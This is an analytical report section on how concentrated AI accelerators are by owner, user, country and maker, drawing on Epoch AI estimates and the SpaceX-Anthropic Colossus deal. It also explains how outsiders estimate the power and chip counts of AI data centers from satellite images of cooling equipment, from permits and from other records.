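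The assumption about demand matters as much as the one about efficiency. A hundredfold increase in token use would bring it to 500 billion tokens per second. About 550 million agents running nonstop would use that many if each wrote 35 tokens per second and read 25 for every one it wrote. If token use instead grew 3.8-fold a year, like Google's API traffic, the world would need only about 70 million H100-equivalents even with no gain in efficiency, and some chips would be idle.

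In the first scenario, accelerators become less of a barrier for a single organisation, even as the world's total grows. A service with 100,000 simultaneous users of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each with 128,000 tokens of context and 90% of it cached, needs about 1,500 GB200s today. After two years of the efficiency gains in that scenario, it would need about 320 of the same chips. In the second scenario, it would still need about 1,500, and its operator would have to outbid others for them.

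The price of the strongest models would be the earliest sign of which scenario is under way. In a shortage, that price and the rent for old chips such as the H100 should rise, and surcharges for long contexts should return. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March, some Claude subscribers used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while demand for its coding agent surged. But by November, OpenAI's list price for its strongest model was a fifth lower than its predecessor's.

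Low prices could reflect either efficient models or weak demand. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether token use is still growing tenfold and whether the chips are busy. Revenue is another clue. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. They also calculate that the leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. The most useful figure would be the average number of active parameters used per token sold, but the largest providers do not publish it.

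## Who owns and uses the accelerators

The third step of the argument is that few organisations can have tens of thousands of accelerators. "Have" is ambiguous because the company that owns a chip may rent it to another, the data center may be in a different country from both, and other companies designed and manufactured the chip. Concentration can therefore differ a lot depending on whether it is measured by owner, user, location or maker, as it does for one large data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

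### Colossus 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. SpaceX has since bought xAI and now owns the data center. In May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, one of xAI's direct rivals. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. So the owner is SpaceX, the user is Anthropic and the place is Memphis, while Nvidia designed the chips and TSMC manufactured them, mostly in Taiwan.

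Both companies had practical reasons for the deal. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, and customers kept running into usage limits. Anthropic doubled its coding agent's five-hour limits on the day it announced the deal, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

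Bloomberg found that SpaceX itself had trouble using Colossus 1 because of mismatched chips and communication delays between the site and SpaceX's other data centers, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also attributes the trouble to the mix of chip types, which made the site a poor place to train Grok but did not stop Anthropic from using it for inference. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its newer site, Colossus 2, according to its stock-market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

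The terms of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have changed quickly, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. By October, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. These chips could therefore have a different main user within months without changing owner or location.

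### Owners

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equal to roughly 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three quarters of Google's computing power came from its own TPUs, while the other four companies relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

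Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each supplier has sold, mostly from the supplier's revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit speed. Chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. The figures are uncertain even for Google, the largest owner, whose TPUs have a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

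Chinese companies own about 5% of the total and SpaceX about 3%. That leaves roughly a fifth, or 4 million H100-equivalents, for smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and everyone else. In principle that is enough for 80 fleets of 50,000. Many of these owners have far fewer than 50,000 and a few have far more, but the "few organisations" with fleets this large could still number several dozen.

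The ranking may have changed in 2026. According to *Anthropic要跑？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, the bank Nomura reports that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026, and expects SpaceX to receive 20% to 40% of the 72-chip racks Nvidia ships in 2027. If that is right, the five companies' share may fall, although ownership would not necessarily spread to many more organisations.

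### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so a list of owners leaves out two of the most important AI developers. In September 2026, Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates of the total computing power that five leading laboratories used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's main estimate of the chips then in operation.

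| Laboratory | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | | 38% |

The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Researchers converted this into computing power using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of older and newer ones. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion by plausible rental prices gives a similar estimate.

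Evidence about Anthropic is less direct. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) draws on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, on reports that its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's, and on an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The first two figures are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

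For DeepMind and Meta, the hard part is estimating how the parent company divides its chips among different uses. Google has said that about half its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as search and advertising. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI gives each such unknown a range of plausible values, though some of these ranges are guesses. It then draws from the ranges many times and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results.

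The laboratories' combined share also depends on how many chips were running. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than the 15 million that Epoch AI had published in January. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation. If it takes six months, only 12 million were in operation, and the five laboratories' share rises to 51%. That share is probably too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. However, the table leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Counting those chips might add about 5 percentage points to the share. Epoch AI concludes that the five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

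The rest went to smaller AI developers, open models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and scientific uses. Leading laboratories therefore account for a smaller share of use than the five big companies do of ownership. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because Google and Meta also use many of their chips outside their AI laboratories.

No comparable estimate covers 2026 yet, but the Colossus 1 deal alone would change the table a lot. Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving them from SpaceX to Anthropic would raise Anthropic's end-of-2025 total by a quarter and halve that of SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic has also added much more compute since then. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual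 rate of almost $40 billion, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

### Whether two laboratories could take most of it

In May, Epoch AI worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose the two together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their growth factor is then a third higher than the world's, and

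share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ.

The formula gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It passes 100% after 5.6 years, so the growth rates have to change before then. Epoch AI calls the calculation a naive illustration.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result substantially. If the two laboratories start with 15%, the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate, they reach 63% after five years. If they start with 20% but their growth factor is only a tenth higher than the world's, they reach 32%.

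Newer figures show about the same gap between leading AI developers' growth and the world's. The world's capacity grew 2.6-fold, rather than threefold, in the latest year that Li measured. According to Josh You, spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The midpoint, 3.5, is about a third higher than the world's rate. However, spending and computing power can grow at different rates because prices change. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, but rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026 as of May.

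Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come much sooner. He predicts that the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to the Chinese news item *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from 华尔街见闻. He reasons that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions outweigh all older capacity. Taking half of new capacity would bring their share of the total close to 50% but never above it, so the forecast holds only if they also take more than half of what the industry adds in 2028.

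Several things could stop the trend. The most certain is that the two companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. Once they have most of it, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers increase the total. Quadrupling the total every year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Two doublings would bring it to nearly 4%, which seems possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

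Money could run short before that. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a net loss of $23.3 billion, largely because of computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes much of its future cloud spending whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. So far, lenders and suppliers don't seem worried enough to hold it back. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to block growth.

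Owners could also keep more chips for themselves. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which get much of their rented computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Countries and suppliers

Computing power is even more concentrated by nationality than by company. The five largest US owners alone have 71%, while all Chinese companies together have just over 5%, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. The Chinese share, which includes Huawei's chips, has been falling. Huawei's chips have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

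The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling is probably too small to change the figure much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, which would be at most a tenth of the recorded Chinese stock. Nobody has published a comparable figure for rented chips.

A developer can build a competitive model with a small share of the world's chips. Moonshot AI reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, about 2% of China's recorded stock and just over 0.1% of the chips operating worldwide.

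US cloud companies build data centers in many countries, so a company's nationality doesn't determine where its chips are. Epoch AI's ownership data don't cover location, so how chips are distributed among countries is less certain than how they are distributed among companies. Concentration by site is low. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 2% of the world's operating capacity, and Amazon's Indiana campus had about 3%.

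Concentration is highest among the makers. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon designed most of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. All three depend on TSMC to manufacture their leading chips. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC and the memory makers buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from one Dutch company, ASML.

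This matters for governance because a supplier can affect every user at once. US export controls reduced Chinese companies' supply of Nvidia chips without anyone having to know which company would use them or for what. By contrast, rules for the largest users would cover perhaps five laboratories and leave out more than half of the world's computing power.

### From long contexts to few organisations

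The evidence so far shows that accelerators are concentrated, but long contexts may have little to do with it. The argument that long contexts cause this concentration also requires showing that a developer needs a large fleet to offer them, that only a few developers can get one, and that a small operator can't offer the same thing with a smaller fleet.

**Capital.** At the $5.30 per GPU-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the fleets estimated earlier would cost very different amounts:

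| Task | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 | $370,000 a year |
| Serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 100,000 simultaneous users, 128,000-token inputs, 90% cached | 1,500 | $70 million a year |
| Train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 | 20,000 for 60 days | $150 million |
| Serve Kimi K2.6 to 100,000 simultaneous users, 128,000-token inputs, no caching | 24,000 | $1.1 billion a year |
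| Train with 10²⁷ FLOP | 214,000 for 60 days | $1.6 billion |

(The price is only an illustration, because the newest chips rent for more and older ones for much less. Hyperstack charged about $2 per hour for each H100.)

Thousands of companies could afford the first row, but few the last. A long context window does not determine which row a developer is in, because 128,000-token inputs appear in both the second and fourth rows.

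Anthropic's accounts suggest that it needs chips more for research than for serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025. Long contexts may add to research costs, for example when models are trained on long tasks, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

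**Scarce chips and long contracts.** Money alone may not be enough to get a large fleet of accelerators. Anthropic describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its contracts run for up to 20 years, and it has agreed to pay $125.2 billion under five-year leases for chips in data centers that partners will run. A startup can't credibly promise a supplier that much. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that, because of the shortage, it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left.

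In 2026 anyone could still rent an eight-chip server by the hour, and even the SpaceX agreements allow an exit at 90 days' notice. But short contracts become expensive or disappear in a shortage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed $5.0 billion of costlier short-term compute in one quarter. Among small operators, a shortage therefore mainly hurts those trying to grow quickly.

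Large operators can put more requests in each batch, which makes each token cheaper, but this advantage stops growing at a modest batch size. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, one rack reaches its maximum output at 869 simultaneous requests with 8,000-token inputs, and at 130 with 25,000-token inputs. Longer contexts therefore reduce the scale an operator needs to be efficient, whereas the argument depends on their increasing it.

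Large operators can more easily keep their chips busy. A company whose staff use a model only during a 40-hour working week leaves its own chips idle three quarters of the time, so each token costs about four times as much as with constant use. A global service has customers in every time zone and can use quiet hours for research. A small company can avoid paying for idle time by renting chips by the hour. It can also buy tokens from a large provider, which is cheaper still for many companies but adds to concentration.

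A service can consist of many independent copies of the model, each on as few as eight chips. This is why Colossus 1 could serve Anthropic's customers even though SpaceX found the site hard to use for training. Many small organisations could run such copies at different sites, but Anthropic rented all 220,000 of Colossus 1's GPUs because it had the customers. The hardware therefore doesn't force concentration, but many organisations won't necessarily share the work.

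OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the world's largest users of AI chips by renting them, and own hardly any. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). An organisation can therefore enter the field without first building data centers.

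Companies that rent compute depend on a few large suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors about this dependence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, but also its competitors, investors and customers, and they could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. Anthropic has reduced the risk by renting from several companies and developing software that assigns work to four makes of chip, which would be difficult for a smaller company. Suppliers don't always have the stronger position, though. SpaceX now gets more than half of its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

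**Open models.** People who only want to use a capable long-context model don't have to depend on a few large developers, since Kimi K3 runs on a single server and anyone can download its weights. The developer can't take back downloaded copies. But only a handful of companies train open models of this size, and any of them could keep its next model closed, as many developers have done before. Access would then depend on the few large developers again once the downloaded models became outdated.

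How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a lag that short, any ability that only the largest laboratories have would be available to everyone else within half a year.

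The real gap is probably larger, because the index compares only models that the public can use and misses any stronger ones that a laboratory keeps for itself. A four-month lag is also a larger difference in capability when progress is fast, especially if a laboratory uses its best model to develop the next. The four-month figure predates Kimi K3 and several closed models, so the lag in late 2026 could be longer or shorter.

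Even a lag twice as long would limit what an observer could learn from the size of a developer's fleet. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not among the five laboratories in Epoch AI's table, have both trained models with over a trillion parameters and million-token windows on a tiny fraction of the world's chips. The largest users of compute are the most likely to have the strongest models at any given time, but other developers can build models nearly as strong.

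## What outsiders can see of AI data centers

The fourth step of the argument is that outsiders can see installations with tens of thousands of accelerators. Seeing one could mean noticing that someone is building a data center, establishing that it is for AI, or working out how many chips are inside. A large building site is fairly easy to notice because it is visible to satellites for a year or more. The chips are never visible from above, so analysts infer their number from the equipment outside, mainly the cooling equipment.

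### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI uses this approach for a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators along its sides, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its chips can draw.

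To estimate that capacity, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The power available to the computers is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power covers the servers and network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Total site power, which includes cooling, is usually 1.2 times the IT power for large cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

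The next formula gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.28 kilowatts with its share of the server's other parts. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to 1.45 kilowatts per H100. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s.

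Outside analysts rarely know which chips are in a data center building. Epoch AI usually assumes they are the ones the building's owner was buying about three months before it opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU.

### Google Omaha, building by building

Google's data center in north-west Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much each of these steps affects the result. Valley News Today reports that Google announced the roughly 260-acre site in 2022 and began operating it in 2024 while construction continued. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that three buildings now have 237 megawatts of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. The table splits Epoch AI's running totals by building, and the last column divides IT power by H100-equivalents.

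| Building | Estimated opening | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 (projected) | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 (projected) | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The power estimate is the most reliable part. Epoch AI expects 80% of the IT power estimates in its database to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, this gives a range of about 170 to 330 megawatts, or 140,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents assuming the same mix of chips. The errors for the three buildings are unlikely to cancel out, because the same model covers all three and their cooling equipment is similar.

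Epoch AI has also checked its cooling model against a permit for this site. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from a picture of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The figures match closely, but it is unclear what they cover. Epoch AI presents the towers as belonging to one building, yet a building with 79 megawatts of IT power should need less than 100 megawatts of cooling, so the 210.5 megawatts probably covers more than one building.

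Opening dates are another source of error. Epoch AI based its date for Building 2 on a roof that had been finished for eight months and cooling towers that looked just completed. The last image of Building 3, from mid-May 2026, shows a little work remaining, and the opening at the end of June is an estimate. If Building 3 had not yet opened, the site would have only 88,000 H100-equivalents.

The type of chip matters even more. All three buildings have the same estimated power, so Building 3's estimated compute is almost three times Building 1's only because of the assumption that it contains newer TPUs. If it had the same mix of chips as Building 2, it would have 48,000 H100-equivalents instead of 111,000, and the whole site would have 136,000. Epoch AI has already lowered its estimate for the first two buildings from 108,000 to 88,000 without changing its estimate of their power.

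Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but labels this "speculative", because Google could equally use the site for its search engine or cloud customers.

Permits can show who is building a data center and what they plan to add, though not always directly. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to allow 76 more large emergency generators and 24 cooling towers at a data center in the same part of Omaha (*Westwood Solutions LLC*). The address fits Google's site, but the notice lists Westwood Solutions as the applicant and doesn't mention Google, so a search of the state's records for "Google" would miss it.

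### Telling an AI building from an ordinary one

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but only two of them seem to be for AI. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images to work out which. The roofs in the western and southern zones are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the northern zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the average server, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore left the whole northern zone out of their analysis.

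Four apparently finished buildings remained, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power capacity. Satellite images showed signs that three of them were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and a turning fan moves in between. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth building to open by December 2026, partly because of a local government notice about its completion.

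A running building may still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district. That leaves 170 megawatts for the three open buildings. The correction is sensible, but any one owner's occupancy may differ greatly from the district average, and satellite images can't show how many racks are occupied.

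To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips start operating four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. To check the 910C count, they compared it with the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Horinger would have about 11% of those, which seems reasonable for one of the company's main sites.

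Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.85, based on the 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A developer that depends on Huawei's chips therefore has to build a site with about two and a half times as much power for the same computation. Export controls on Nvidia chips may thus make Chinese AI projects somewhat easier to see.

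Other sites are harder to classify. Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, handle both AI and ordinary cloud work. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that they have over a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI can still recognise these buildings by their shape, and identified a new site in Mississippi by comparing it with one in Indiana. However, its cooling model can't estimate their power.

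Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can also make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. New designs will bring more such problems. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis described a visit to an 800-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia whose cooling system has no central chillers.

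### Checking what companies announce

Images are most reliable for following construction at a known address. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on two sites, Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus 1 in Memphis. (Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

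Khazna, a data-center company, announced the 100-megawatt Ajman site in October 2024 and said that construction had begun. An image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which supports this claim. In April 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame only neared completion around August. Khazna may have meant something other than this frame by "steel structures". The company first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later changed this to December 2026 for the initial phase.

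In Memphis, the study tried to estimate power from substations. The local utility had published a satellite picture that labeled an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A later picture showed a third, about as large as the second, so the study inferred another 150 megawatts. The estimate matches the utility's figures, but it wasn't a blind test, because the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts several months before the later picture was taken. Estimates from the cooling equipment varied much more, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

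Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, while xAI had permission for only 15, according to the study. After the photographs and complaints from residents, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

In a similar case, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt when, according to a satellite image published by Epoch AI's researchers, it had only 350 megawatts of cooling. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported the discrepancy. Colossus 2 did reach one gigawatt later in 2026. Dated satellite images can show whether an announcement like this describes existing capacity or a plan.

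The Federation of American Scientists is much less optimistic about finding unknown sites. It concluded in its study that images alone may not be enough, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's experience suggests that images are often enough once another source has given a rough location. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found them by searching images of one county for freshly cleared land. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

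### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 large US data centers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their combined computing power at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of the roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites account for 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. On December 3, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the compute at the sites and the world total are uncertain.

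According to Epoch AI, the database now has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. They range from under 50 megawatts to 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2. The 13 sites added since September raised coverage by only two percentage points. Researchers generally start with the largest sites, and the world's total keeps growing, so each further point of coverage takes more work.

The half of the world's AI compute missing from Epoch AI's data isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and hasn't yet analysed every site it could. That half may include many well-known buildings as well as some that nobody outside the industry has noticed, and the coverage figure doesn't show how much compute is in each group.

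Coverage is probably much better for the largest sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes its data include most of the sites that hold or will hold the record for computing power from 2024 to 2028. This is plausible for the United States, where such a site involves utilities, contractors, local officials and often angry neighbours. It is harder to be sure about China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is the site described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. It has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, and ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses it.

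Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for SemiAnalysis is over 24 gigawatts in more than 1,000 facilities, including some not used for AI. They counted building by building, so their estimate is presumably better than most, but only paying customers can see the full data.

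### Records other than pictures

Each kind of record fills a different gap in the images, and most have gaps of their own.

Estimates of chip sales give a rough total for the world's AI compute, which pictures of data centers can't provide. Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing this total with the compute at known sites, which shows how much is still unaccounted for. The two sources aren't fully independent, though. Epoch AI's figure for the chips SpaceX owns comes from its analysis of the company's data centers, so it can't also serve as a check on that analysis. Epoch AI therefore uses only the independent parts of the sales data.

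Customs data record the value of the servers and processors that cross a border each month. A sudden rise in a country's imports can reveal a large project before it opens. But the product categories are too broad to identify the model of chip, and the published totals usually don't name the buyer. The data also miss smuggled chips and chips made domestically.

**Grid connections.** Utilities need to know about large new customers years ahead, and some of that information becomes public. The Memphis utility published its plans for Colossus 1, and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has published announcements of large new loads. A site with its own gas turbines can open before its grid connection is ready, as Colossus 2 did, but in the US the turbines need an air permit.

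**Permits.** Almost every US data center needs an air-pollution permit for its backup diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and power. Analysts used to be able to estimate a site's total power demand from these figures, because operators bought enough backup for the whole site. The largest AI sites increasingly have backup power well below their peak demand. Some countries and counties don't publish permits.

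**Company documents** can be the best source when they exist. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, disclosed both the site's power capacity and its number of GPUs in a 2024 report. Private companies have fewer disclosure duties. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the largest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators.

**Leaks and local approvals.** Journalists sometimes learn of plans that images can't show. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation of sites that local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, had approved. TechNode (2026) relays another Bloomberg report, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users' requests. Because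 both reports concern plans, the chips may not arrive in those numbers.

Combining records narrows the uncertainty. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. That is a good result, but Abilene is one of the most closely watched building sites in the world. For a smaller site in a country with few public records, an analyst may have only one picture and a guess about the chips.

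Records of data centers' customers are missing everywhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would require sellers of chips or computing time to check who their customers are. Rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so even a perfect chip count may not show whose models are running.

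### What size of project can stay out of sight

An H100-equivalent uses an average of 1.2 kilowatts of IT power at Omaha and 0.85 at Colossus 2. At about 1.1 kilowatts each, 50,000 H100-equivalents need about 55 megawatts. A data center that size is a large building, but it is under 5% of the size of Colossus 2 and close to the size of many data centers that have nothing to do with AI. SemiAnalysis tracks over 5,000 facilities outside China with a combined capacity of about 87 gigawatts, an average of about 17 megawatts each, so three average facilities together have nearly enough power for 50,000 H100-equivalents.

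The table applies the same reasoning to the fleets estimated earlier, with an assumed IT power of 2.1 kilowatts per Nvidia Blackwell chip, in line with Colossus 2, and 1.45 kilowatts per H200.

| Task | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 GB300s | 0.02 MW |
| Serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 100,000 simultaneous users, 128,000-token inputs, 90% cached | 1,500 GB200s | 3 MW |
| Train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 | 20,000 H200s | 29 MW |
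| Serve Kimi K2.6 to 100,000 simultaneous users, 128,000-token inputs, no caching | 24,000 GB200s | 50 MW |
| Train with 10²⁷ FLOP in 60 days | 214,000 B200s | 450 MW |

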